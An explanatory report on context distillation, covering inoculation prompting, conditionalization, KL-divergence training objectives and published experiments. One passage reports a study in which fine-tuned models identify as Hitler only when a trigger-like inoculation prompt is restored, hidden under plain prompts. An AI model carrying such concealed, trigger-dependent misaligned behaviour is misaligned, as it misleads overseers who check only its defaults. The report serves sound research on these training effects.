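# Context distillation: does behavior that depended on a prompt become a language model's default when the prompt is removed from training?

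## What is context distillation, and what does it test?

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. A developer gives the model a prompt, such as a list of principles or a description of a character, and collects the model's answers. The developer then trains the same model to give those answers without the prompt.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text (a token), picking one, and repeating. Its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, are set by training on a very large body of writing. The two usual ways to change how a finished chatbot behaves are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means putting instructions in the model's input, often in a system prompt that comes before the user's first message. This doesn't change the weights, so the effect lasts only while the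 instructions remain in the input. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with a desired answer. This changes the weights, so it can affect every later conversation.

A model's context is whatever it reads before it answers, such as a system prompt, a document, a persona description, or its own worked steps. Its default behavior is what it does without special instructions. Context distillation changes the model's weights to reproduce the effect of a context, so that the effect becomes part of its default behavior. Researchers developed the method for practical reasons, but it also bears on a general question about fine-tuning: whether a model learns less from an example when the prompt already asks for the behavior the example shows.

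### The explaining-away account

Suppose every training example opens with an instruction to speak Spanish and shows an assistant answering in Spanish. A model that follows instructions already gives those answers a high probability, so the examples teach it little about speaking Spanish. Without the instruction, the same answers would be very unlikely, and training would have to change the weights a lot to make them likely. According to the explaining-away account, training changes a model's default behavior little whenever the training context already predicts the behavior. The name comes from reasoning about causes, where a wet lawn is much weaker evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler was on.

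*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding that made the account prominent. The team took short math word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, and had a model rewrite the worked solutions in Spanish and in capital letters. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the result and tested it on 100 unrelated prompts from a different collection. A second model judged whether each reply was in Spanish and whether it was in capitals. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 showed both habits on the unrelated prompts. In another run, the only change was that the team put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, and left it out at test time. This model almost never replied in Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was about capital letters instead, the model replied in Spanish but not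 in capitals.

No training example showed capitalized English. The model produced it because the training prompt asked for only one of the two habits in the examples. Tan and colleagues call this method inoculation prompting. It adds a prompt asking for an unwanted trait to the training input, so that the model shows the trait less when the prompt is removed.

The team repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and published more exact numbers. With a test prompt that asked for concise answers, 75 percent of the Spanish-inoculated model's replies were in capitalized English and none were in uncapitalized Spanish. The model inoculated against capitals replied in uncapitalized Spanish 96 percent of the time. A model fine-tuned with only a bland system prompt rarely showed one habit without the other (2 percent of replies at most), since it had learned the two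 together. Default behavior evidently depends a little on which neutral prompt is used to measure it. When the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Spanish-inoculated model's 75 percent fell to 35 percent, with 4 percent of replies in uncapitalized Spanish and the rest showing both habits or neither.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt has this effect because it makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change. Their best evidence is a two-stage experiment. First they trained Qwen to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Then they trained it further on German answers only, all under "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish under "You are Bob". When the second stage used "You are a helpful assistant" instead of the Alice prompt, German spread to Bob as well. It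 also spread when they kept the Alice prompt but skipped the first stage. The German training used the same prompt and answers with or without the first stage, so the only difference was how likely the model already was to answer in German as Alice, which is the factor that should matter if the explanation is right. A similar experiment with capital letters gave less consistent results. A learned association with Bob worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but one with Alice worked less well than an explicit instruction to use capitals.

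Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found further evidence for this in a concurrent paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Prompts that drew out a behavior more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the account a general form. They work with preference training, in which a model learns to favor answers that people or other models have rated higher. Under their assumptions, the push that training gives to an answer is a sum of terms, one for each trait that the ratings happen to favor. Let *u* be an unwanted trait, *P* a prompt that asks for it, and *c* a score for how strongly an answer *y* to a question *x* shows it. The prompt explains the trait if

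log π₀(*y* | *x*, *P*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*) ≈ λ log *c*(*x*, *y*),

where π₀ is the model before training and λ a constant. The left side is the amount by which the prompt alone raises the log-probability of the answer. If that amount roughly matches the term for *u* in the sum, training has no more work to do on *u*, and the weights take up only the remainder. To put invented numbers on it: if the data call for a push of 5 towards Spanish and 3 towards capitals, and the prompt already supplies the 5, training adds the 3. Take the prompt away and the 5 goes with it.

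The sum depends on the traits being statistically independent, and real traits often are not. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the prompt about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals, and Tan and colleagues could not identify why. Still, the prediction did reasonably well when Bhalla and colleagues tested it. They planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in about 5 percent of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Inoculation prompts during preference training substantially reduced these traits, though the amount varied by trait.

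### A rival explanation, and what "default" leaves out

A model may produce a similar result just by learning to behave in a certain way when a certain phrase is in the prompt, whatever the phrase means. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization, meaning that after fine-tuning, a behavior appears much more strongly when some feature of the training prompt is present than when it is absent. In principle, any fixed phrase could have this effect, and every trait in the training data, wanted or unwanted, would become tied to it.

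Riché and Warncke reran the Spanish and capitals experiment. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both habits, though it should have suppressed only the one it named. When they replaced the fixed prompt with many rephrasings, the wanted habit returned, but so did some of the unwanted one. These results favor conditionalization. But prompts irrelevant to both habits suppressed neither in this setting and even helped both spread, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any fixed phrase would work. Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Riché and Warncke think the earlier results are right about the direction of the effect, that conditionalization explains part of its size in at least some settings, and that nobody can yet say how large a part.

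Under both explanations, the behavior has not gone away. A model's *default behavior* is narrower than what it can or tends to do under some prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which fine-tuning data lead models to identify as Adolf Hitler. In one run, the inoculation prompt asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler when tested with no system prompt, but 90 percent of answers did when the inoculation prompt was restored. Tan and colleagues saw a milder version in their models, where prompts resembling the inoculation prompt readily brought back the suppressed trait. A claim that training left the defaults unchanged therefore applies only to plain prompts.

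### Turning the account around

Context distillation trains a model on answers written with some context, but removes that context from the training input. If the weights have little to learn when the context is present, then they should have to learn the behavior when it is removed. The natural experiment is to collect answers that a model wrote with some context and train two copies of the model on them, one with the original context in its training input and one without it.

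| | Context kept | Context removed |
|---|---|---|
| Training input | "You always speak in Spanish. What is the opposite of yes?" | "What is the opposite of yes?" |
| Target answer | "No. Lo contrario de «sí» es «no»." | "No. Lo contrario de «sí» es «no»." |
| Probability of that answer before training | High | Very low |
| Expected default afterwards, on the explaining-away account | English, much as before | Spanish |

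The right-hand column is context distillation. Alone, it proves little, because nearly any view of fine-tuning implies that a model trained on Spanish answers to plain questions will start answering plain questions in Spanish. The difference between the columns tests the explaining-away account. If the context-kept copy also spoke Spanish by default, the context would have made no difference and the account would be wrong. Even a large difference would not settle the matter, since it would also be expected under conditionalization. A third copy, trained with an irrelevant sentence in place of the instruction, helps distinguish the two views. It should learn Spanish as a default if the explaining-away account is right, but tie its Spanish to the irrelevant sentence if the conditionalization view is right.

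Tan and colleagues' experiment resembles context distillation but isn't an example of it. Their two main runs used the same answers, one with an explanatory prompt and one without. But a separate model, instructed to translate, produced the Spanish solutions. GPT-4.1 didn't write them in response to the prompt "You always speak in Spanish". In context distillation, the model writes the answers itself after reading the context. This matters for the argument because it almost guarantees that the context predicts the answers well.

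### Where the method came from

The term "context distillation" goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic. They had found that a raw language model behaved like an assistant when given a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt was about 4,600 words long. It took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens their models could read at once, and the computer had to process it again for each conversation.

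Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt raises the probability it assigns to similar text, whereas prompting it with that text changes what it predicts will come next. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. Given the list as a prompt, a model will confidently predict 64. If it is fine-tuned on the list instead, it will not predict 64 without preceding numbers, although it will pick up the pattern quickly if someone starts counting. To keep the effect of prompting, they trained the model to match, without the prompt, the probabilities it had assigned with the prompt. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of their tests, though not on all.

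Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method. They objected that the gains from instructions and worked reasoning disappear when that text is removed, and that the text can be more than ten times as long as the task itself. They compare the remedy to learning a friend's phone number, which people recall digit by digit at first and later type from habit. They distinguish the method from older forms of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model with different weights. In context distillation, the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in the text they are given and, in some cases, in how much of the teacher's output the student has to reproduce.

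Both teams wanted to save space and computation while keeping what a prompt had gained them. It became natural to read the method as a test of explaining away only later, after work on inoculation prompting had shown how much leaving a prompt in during training could change what a model learns. Many studies of context distillation never trained the context-kept copy, because someone who only wants to get rid of a prompt has no reason to train with it. Those studies can show how far a behavior moved into the defaults, but not whether it would also have moved with the prompt left in.

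### Measuring how much moved

For that narrower question it helps to have one number that allows comparison across studies. Call it the gap closed:

gap closed = (student − unprompted base model) ÷ (prompted teacher − unprompted base model)

All three scores must come from the same test. Suppose a model gives polite refusals 20 percent of the time by default, 80 percent with a prompt, and 65 percent without the prompt after context distillation. The prompt raised the rate by 60 points and the student kept 45 of them, so the gap closed is 45/60, or 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that none of the prompt's effect carried over, and a value of 1 would mean that the student without the prompt matches the teacher with it.

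Snell and colleagues distilled task instructions, including a few examples, into an 11-billion-parameter model and tested it on ten language tasks, scoring each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. With neither instructions nor training, the model scored 9.0, a low score to be expected because it had no way of knowing what the task was. With instructions in the prompt, it scored 43.4. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, so the gap closed is 25.7 ÷ 34.4, again about 0.75. Snell and colleagues also come closest to using this measure themselves. In a related experiment on written explanations, they recorded how much each task gained from having the explanations in the prompt and how much it gained from distillation, then compared the two gains across tasks without dividing one by the other.

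This report uses the ratio for comparison, but it is not a standard measure in the field. It can be computed only for studies that give all three numbers. It is also unreliable when the prompt had little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small change in any score greatly changes the ratio.

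## How does training without the prompt move its effect into the weights?

Context distillation trains the student to match the teacher one token at a time. Take a question *x*, a context *c* and an answer of which some part *h* is already written. The teacher reads *c*, *x* and *h* and gives every possible next token *v* a probability. The student does the same without *c*. Call the teacher's probabilities *q* and the student's *p*:

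*q*(*v*) = π₀(*v* | *c*, *x*, *h*)

*p*(*v*) = πθ(*v* | *x*, *h*)

Here π₀ is the original model with its weights frozen, and πθ is the model in training, with weights θ. Training changes θ to bring *p* closer to *q*. The usual measure of the distance between them is the KL divergence:

D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) log [*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)], summed over all tokens *v*.

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and its value depends on the order of its two arguments. Forward KL, D(*q* ‖ *p*), weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student almost never produces something the teacher often produces. Reverse KL, D(*p* ‖ *q*), weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often produces something the teacher would avoid. Published versions of the method differ in which divergence they use and in who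 writes the text.

### Three versions of the procedure

In the original version neither model writes anything. Askell and colleagues define the loss as

L(θ) = D(p₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ pθ(*X*)),

where *C* is the fixed prompt, *X* is a passage from a large body of existing text, p₀ is the initial model and pθ the model in training. The teacher's only job is to assign probabilities to text that other people wrote. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, followed the same recipe and set out its steps:

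1. Put the prompt of sample conversations in front of a passage. Half the passages come from the pretraining data. The other half come from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with the question as the user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply.
2. Run the pretrained 52-billion-parameter model over the result, and store the 50 highest log-probabilities at each position after the prompt, along with the tokens they belong to.
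3. Take the prompt away, run the model in training over the same passage, and reduce the KL divergence between the stored probabilities and its own.

Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take far more space, so everything outside the top 50 goes into a 51st category. The loss at one position is then

Σ *q*ₖ log(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ) + *q*ᵣ log(*q*ᵣ / *p*ᵣ),

where *k* runs over the 50 stored tokens and *r* stands for all the rest. Bai and colleagues trained on 350 million tokens in this way, which is less than a thousandth of the 400 billion that the earlier Anthropic models had read in pretraining. They used the same stored numbers for models of every size. Only the largest model was learning from itself, and its loss fell to very low values.

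Snell and colleagues have the teacher write the text. A developer supplies a source of questions D, a teacher template T₁ that adds the instructions to a question, a student template T₂ that adds little or nothing, and a function *f* that cuts the final answer out of the teacher's output. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a question *x* from D.
2. Let the frozen teacher write an output *y* in response to T₁(*x*).
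3. Change the student's weights to raise log Pθ(*f*(*y*) | T₂(*x*)), the log-probability of the extracted answer given the shorter prompt.

If *f* keeps the whole output, this has the same goal as minimizing forward KL, because the average of that log-probability equals minus the forward KL, minus a term for the teacher's randomness that the student's weights cannot affect. A single sampled token is a noisy substitute for the full list of probabilities, so Snell and colleagues drew 100 tokens at each position and used their frequencies as *q*. Training on text that the teacher wrote is called off-policy distillation.

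Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write instead:

1. Draw a question *x* and let the student answer it without the context.
2. Run the teacher over the context, the question and the student's answer, to get *q* at every position.
3. Reduce the average reverse KL over the answer, L(θ) = E[(1/|*y*|) Σₜ D(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ)].

E is the average over questions and the student's answers *y*, |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer, and *t* runs over its positions. To save computation, the sum includes only the 256 tokens with the highest probability under the student at each position. The teacher doesn't need to generate any text, but the student has to generate new answers throughout training because its behavior keeps changing.

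### One choice between French and English

Suppose a model answers a question in French with probability 0.02 by default and 0.95 when its prompt tells it to. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the language as a single choice between French and English. With the context removed, *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.95, and the forward KL is

0.95 log(0.95 / 0.02) + 0.05 log(0.05 / 0.98) ≈ 3.67 − 0.15 = 3.52 nats.

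A model computes such a probability from an unbounded score, the logit *z*, as *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the forward KL with respect to *z* is *p* − *q*, here −0.93. Because the slope is negative, raising *z*, and so the probability of French, lowers the loss. The slope can't exceed 1 in size, so training pushes towards French nearly as strongly as this loss allows.

Training on sampled answers gives the same slope on average. A French answer gives a slope of 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, and an English answer gives +0.02. With 95 French answers in every 100, the average is −0.93.

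If the context stays in the student's input, teacher and student are the same model reading the same text, so *p* = *q* = 0.95. Both logarithms are log 1, so the loss and its slope are zero. Matching probabilities therefore leaves the weights unchanged, however long training runs, and the model still answers in French 2 percent of the time without the context. The same holds for every other property of the answers, because teacher and student assign identical probabilities. If training uses sampled answers instead, only the expected update is zero. Each French answer gives a slope of −0.05 and each English one a slope of +0.95, which cancel at exactly 95 to 5. A batch with 97 French answers in 100 has an average slope of −0.02, and a student trained many times on the same small set will fit chance imbalances like this.

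In this pure case, then, the explaining-away account is a matter of arithmetic. It becomes an empirical claim once something breaks the zero, which happens in most real training:

- **Filtering.** If the developer discards the English answers, the slope with the context kept is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, about a twentieth of the −0.98 that the same answers produce without it. But a filter may also select for something the context never mentions. If only short answers survive, the context does little to predict their shortness, and the student may have nearly as much to learn about length with the context as without.
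- **Rewards.** A reward of 1 for each French answer pushes *z* up by *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.0475 with the context and 0.0196 without it, so at first the push is actually stronger when the context is there.
- **Another model's outputs.** A prompt may predict the language of these answers but not their vocabulary or layout. In Tan and colleagues' Spanish experiment, GPT-4.1 therefore still had things to learn with the prompt in place.

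The example covers one question and one logit. The model uses the same weights for every other question, and we cannot work out by arithmetic how much training it towards French on this question will also make it favor French on the others.

### Why rare behavior can start slowly

With reverse KL the French example begins very differently. The loss is about 2.84 nats, not much lower than before, but its slope is

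*p*(1 − *p*)(*z* − *z*₀) = 0.0196 × (−3.89 − 2.94) ≈ −0.13,

where *z*₀ is the teacher's logit. That is a seventh of the forward slope. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny for anything the student rarely does. If the model answered in French once in ten thousand times by default, the forward slope would be −0.95 and the reverse slope about −0.001. The order flips later on. Once the student speaks French more than about 22 percent of the time, reverse KL has the steeper slope, and at 50 percent the two slopes are −0.74 and −0.45.

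Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, compared the two divergences on text written by the teacher. They taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct facts from four collections of passages, and reverse KL gave lower accuracy on all four, by 3.5 to 6.8 percentage points. The gap narrowed to between 1 and 3.5 points when they trained at a temperature of 2, which means dividing all logits by 2 before computing probabilities. In the French example, this would raise the student's probability from 0.02 to 0.125. Their explanation is that reverse KL lets the student settle on a few likely answers and leave out others the teacher could give. They measured accuracy after training, so the disadvantage of reverse KL was more than a slow start.

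Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text also matters, independently of the direction of the KL divergence. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, isolated this factor by using forward KL throughout. The teacher's context contained a question and its correct answer, and the student had to learn to answer without that context. On questions about a recent cyclone, off-policy training, which uses text written by the teacher, reached 78 percent accuracy with about a fifth of the training tokens that on-policy training needed. On-policy training, which uses the student's own text, ended with higher accuracy. The same pattern appeared on chemistry questions, while the final difference was small on questions about a fictional company's internal memo. On-policy training also took nearly four times as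 long per token on the chemistry task, so the difference in speed there was larger than the token counts suggest.

On-policy training starts slowly because of what the student writes. In one example, the question is about a company's marketing team, and both models begin with "Marketing team is". The teacher would next name the team's leaders, who are listed in its context. The student instead gives a generic description, and after that the teacher can do little but continue it. On the chemistry task, the average KL in the first quarter of the student's answers was 3.3 times that in the last quarter. When the teacher writes the answers, they stay tied to the context, so the student has something to learn throughout. But a student trained only on the teacher's text never practices continuing its own, as it must after training. This is the usual explanation for why on-policy training ends higher.

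Talaei and colleagues combine the two by having the student write by default and the teacher supply the next token wherever their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. The method came within 1.4 points of on-policy accuracy on all three tasks and used 38 to 69 percent fewer training tokens. On the company memo, the teacher wrote up to 43 percent of the text early in training and no more than 5 percent by the end.

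### Distilling a medical and a safety prompt

Ye and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on two system prompts that other researchers had optimized, one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for recognizing hateful text. The table shows accuracy on 500 test questions for each prompt. "Off-policy" is their comparison method, in which the teacher generates the text and the student minimizes forward KL.

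| Prompt and model | No prompt, untrained | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

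On-policy students did better in five of the six rows. With 500 questions, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so only the larger leads, such as those of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the medical questions, are convincing. The comparison also changes both which model writes the text and the direction of the KL divergence, so it can't show which change helped.

Oddly, every student in the table beat its own teacher. The gap closed runs from about 1.35 to 2.6, and faithful copying can't explain anything above 1. One possibility is that the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely answer and makes fewer random errors. These rows are good evidence that the unprompted models improved, but they don't reliably show how much of the prompt's effect moved into the weights.

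Ye and colleagues also found that distilled models outperformed prompted ones when the prompt was a list of lessons a model had written for itself after working through some problems. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, Qwen3-1.7B won 6.3 percent of the time without lessons or distillation and 31.4 percent with the best list in its prompt. Without the list, it won 35.2 percent of the time after off-policy distillation and 38.3 percent after on-policy distillation. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-4B in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, were 9.4, 48.4, 51.6 and 53.9 percent, and those for Qwen3-8B on math problems were 75.0, 79.0, 79.5 and 80.9 percent. Ye and colleagues point out that the distilled models trained on problems the prompted model had never seen. They also picked the training checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which somewhat inflates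 the distilled models' results.

They ran IF-Eval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, after this math and game training but not after training with the medical and safety prompts. The difference was clearest on Frozen Lake with randomly chosen lessons, where the score fell from 67.3 to 65.1 off-policy but only to 67.1 on-policy. On math and Sokoban, the two methods were within about half a point of each other, and neither lost a full point. For the safety prompt, they distilled Qwen2.5-7B into the smaller Qwen2.5-3B and used the medical questions to test performance outside the training task. The on-policy student kept its original medical accuracy and finished about 4 points above the off-policy one.

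On-policy training doesn't always protect other abilities this well. When Talaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, its score on the same instruction-following test (by a more lenient measure) fell from 72.9 to 48.4 with off-policy training and to 49.5 with on-policy training. With their mixed method, it fell only to 66.8. Across six general tests, the average loss was 6.6 points off-policy, 4.5 on-policy and 1.4 with the mixed method.

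Ye and colleagues found that the teacher needs to stay fixed. When they updated it along with the student, the Sokoban score was 18.8 instead of 53.9, and the medical score of Qwen2.5-3B was 50.0 instead of 56.8. They also found that distilling a context can help a model that can't use it as a prompt. Putting lessons written by Qwen3-8B in the prompts of smaller Qwen models made them worse at math, but the smaller models improved when they learned from an 8B teacher that had the lessons in its context.

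### New facts, with and without the teacher's probabilities

Facts allow a cleaner measurement than skills, because a model can't easily work out a fact it has never read. Kujanpää and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The model wrote questions about each passage and answered them with the passage in its prompt. The researchers then trained the model without the passage in two ways. Distillation matched the teacher's probabilities, while ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of the tokens in the answers. Both methods left the passage out of the training input, so the comparison measures how much the teacher's probabilities help, not the effect of removing the passage.

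Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 38.2 percent of test questions on the *New York Times* articles without the relevant passage in its prompt and 98.1 percent with it. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy without the passage to 87.5 percent, and distillation raised it to 93.6 percent. Across the four collections, fine-tuning closed 74 to 82 percent of the gap between the untrained model's scores without and with the passage, and distillation closed 88 to 92 percent. Distillation also needed far fewer examples. In a separate run on the same articles, it reached 93.0 percent with 20 training questions for each test question, while fine-tuning needed 200 to reach 93.3 percent.

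Kujanpää and colleagues' explanation is the French arithmetic applied to individual tokens. Much of any answer is ordinary wording that the passage does not affect. There *q* and *p* already agree, so probability matching does not change the student. Training on a sampled token pushes the student towards whatever wording was sampled, and these pushes take many examples to cancel and can damage other knowledge in the meantime. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the model fell from 38.3 to 31.9 after fine-tuning and to 34.0 after distillation. Most of the remaining loss disappeared when half of each training batch consisted of unrelated instructions, on which the student had to match the original model's probabilities with no added context. That version scored 37.2 and learned the facts almost as well.

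They also tested directly whether a student learns less where the context makes less difference. Using answers written by the larger Qwen2.5-72B, they sorted the training data into fifths by the initial KL between Llama with the passage and Llama without it, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each fifth. On the *New York Times* questions, the copy trained on the lowest-KL fifth scored 66.8 percent, the copy trained on the second-highest scored 84.1, and the copy trained on the highest scored 79.8, so accuracy did not always rise with KL. They caution that these are correlations. Easy questions may differ from hard ones in other ways too.

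### The student learns the prompt's effect only where training samples it

Each version of the procedure averages its loss over a set of inputs, and a prompt may matter only for some of them. Suppose the prompt reads "Answer in French, and refuse to give legal advice", but no training question asks for legal advice, so the teacher never refuses. The student can learn to answer in French and match the teacher perfectly, with a loss of zero, yet still give legal advice as readily as before. It would learn to refuse only if training on the other questions happened to generalize that way.

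Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform one of four classification tasks when it saw an index such as "[0]", while the teacher saw the full instructions. After a first round of training, they shuffled the indices and trained again. When each index appeared only with inputs from its own task, the student got 68 percent right under the correct index and 61 percent under a wrong one, because it was recognizing the task from the input and mostly ignoring the index. When they paired every index with inputs from all four tasks, the student got 70 percent right under the correct index and 16 percent under a wrong one. The teacher's instructions were the same both times, but only the second set of inputs required the student to read the index.

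In on-policy training, the sample includes the student's own answers as well as the questions. If only 2 percent of the student's early answers are in French, only those answers give it practice at continuing a French sentence, whatever the questions are.

When the prompt is a document, the practical way to improve distillation is to generate more training questions, but this helps slowly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary distillation recovered 51 percent of the prompted model's score with 20 generated questions per passage, 65 percent with 100, and 99 percent when it trained on the test question itself. The paper's own method instead trains a second network to predict the weight change in one pass over a document.

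## With the same outputs, does dropping the context change what is learned?

In the closest thing to a direct test, dropping the context accounted for almost all the difference in what was learned. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) uses 75 invented but plausible news items, 15 each about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events. Each item comes with five multiple-choice questions about what follows from the news. For example, one item defines a new operation, "addiplication", as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and the correct answer for the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Most questions include a wrong answer that would seem right without the news.

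Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on the text of news items taught them little, although those with 3 billion parameters or more answered the test questions well when the relevant item was in their prompt. Park and colleagues therefore had each model write its own training data. With an item in its prompt, the model wrote questions about it, ten to a conversation. In a separate conversation, again with the item in its prompt, it reasoned through each question and answered it. The researchers instructed it to act as if it already knew the news and not to mention having read it. This produced 1,024 conversations per item. After training on these questions and answers without the news item in the prompt, the larger models came close to their prompted accuracy in mathematics and coding, and improved less in the other three domains.

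Park and colleagues then kept the same questions and answers but put the news back, opening each training example with a short exchange in which the user asks about the topic and the assistant reports the news. Almost all the learning disappeared. When tested without the news, the models did little better on the questions than before training. The same happened when the training text consisted of paraphrases of the news or paragraphs about its implications, and the result held at all six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The results from the two smallest sizes are weak evidence, since those models struggled with the questions even when they could read the news.

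Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. They attribute it to the news making the answer unsurprising, which leaves the model little to learn from the answer's tokens. The update in the French example was zero for the same reason, though the context there was an instruction rather than a fact. The researchers worry that ordinary documents have the same effect. If a textbook defines a term and then uses it for several pages, a model that trains on all of it in one piece may learn the term badly because the definition is always in its context.

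However, the two runs differ in more than the presence of the news. The item appeared in one of the assistant's messages, and training covered everything the assistant wrote, so the context-kept copy was also trained to state the news. If anything, this should have helped it. But *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that an inoculation prompt suppresses other traits in the data more strongly when training covers the prompt as well as the answer, and some of the shadowing may have a similar cause. Park and colleagues also tested every model on single questions with no conversation before them, the format the context-removed copy was trained on. Their comparison doesn't include a run with an unrelated news item in front, which would separate the loss due to the news from the loss due to the unfamiliar format.

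Context does not always displace learning in this way. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained models from scratch on artificial tasks and varied only the number of worked examples in each prompt. As the number of examples grew, the models relied on them more in bit and string manipulation tasks, but not in a modulo-10 task. In a simple cipher task, the change appeared only at the longest prompts. The average size of the training gradient fell only in the tasks where the models came to rely on the examples. This suggests that a context suppresses learning when using it is easier than learning the rule. The definition of addiplication is an extreme case, because without it a model has no way to work out the answer.

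### A prompt that asks for one of two traits

News is either in the prompt or not, but a prompt can also predict a trait to some degree. Wichers and colleagues derived a formula for how much learning should then remain. Let B(*C*) be how strongly a model shows a trait under prompt *C* before training, and A(*C*) how strongly it shows the trait after training with some prompt *s*. Let T* be the level that the training data reward. They assume that training runs until the model reaches this level under the training prompt, so that A(*s*) = T*. They also define

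*k* = [A(neutral) − B(neutral)] ÷ [A(*s*) − B(*s*)],

which is the share of the change under the training prompt that carries over to a neutral prompt. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

A(neutral) − B(neutral) = *k* · [T* − B(*s*)].

Suppose a model's answers score 20 out of 100 for brevity, the training answers score 80, and *k* is 1. Training with a neutral prompt raises the model's score to 80. If the training prompt asks for brevity and already raises the score to 70, training adds only 10, and the model scores 30 once the prompt is removed. If the prompt raises the score to 90, training lowers it by 10, and the model scores 10 without the prompt, less brief than before training. If the prompt lowers the score to 10, training adds 70, and the model scores 90 without the prompt, briefer than if it had trained with a neutral prompt.

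The formula covers both explanations of why a training prompt matters. The bracketed term represents explaining away: the more the prompt already draws out the trait, the less remains to learn. The factor *k* represents conditionalization, and it falls towards 0 if the model ties what it learns to the training prompt. The bracketed term resembles the subtraction that Bhalla and colleagues derive for log-probabilities, but no comparable derivation gives the value of *k*, so only experiments can determine it.

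Wichers and colleagues took 3,372 instructions that people had written for chatbots and split them in half for training and testing. They added a line such as "Write a playful and brief response" to the end of each training instruction and had GPT-4.1 mini write the answers. They then trained two copies of GPT-4.1 mini on those answers. For one copy, they replaced the added line with the neutral "Write a response", which makes it a case of context distillation. For the other, they replaced it with "Write a brief response", which kept half of the original context. GPT-4.1 mini also rated the results for each trait from 0 to 100.

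When tested with the neutral line, the second copy was almost as playful as the first but had learned almost none of the brevity. The method worked less well on a second pair of traits, empathy and playfulness. Training with "Write a playful response" kept the model from becoming playful, but also kept it from becoming empathetic. The formula explains this too, because asking for playfulness also makes answers more empathetic, which leaves less empathy to learn. Wichers and colleagues also saw one case of overshooting and two cases in which a prompt lowered a trait but training with that prompt then raised the trait more than neutral training had.

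To estimate *k*, they rated eight traits, including some that no prompt had named, such as skepticism and optimism. They did this for two sets of answers, with two training prompts for each, which gave 32 estimates. Nearly all were close to 1, though they were somewhat lower where the effects were large. So what the model learned under "Write a brief response" carried over almost entirely to "Write a response". This result fits the explaining-away account better than any so far, and it comes from a model learning from its own prompted answers. But the training and test prompts differed by only one word, so the model had little in the training prompt to associate its behavior with.

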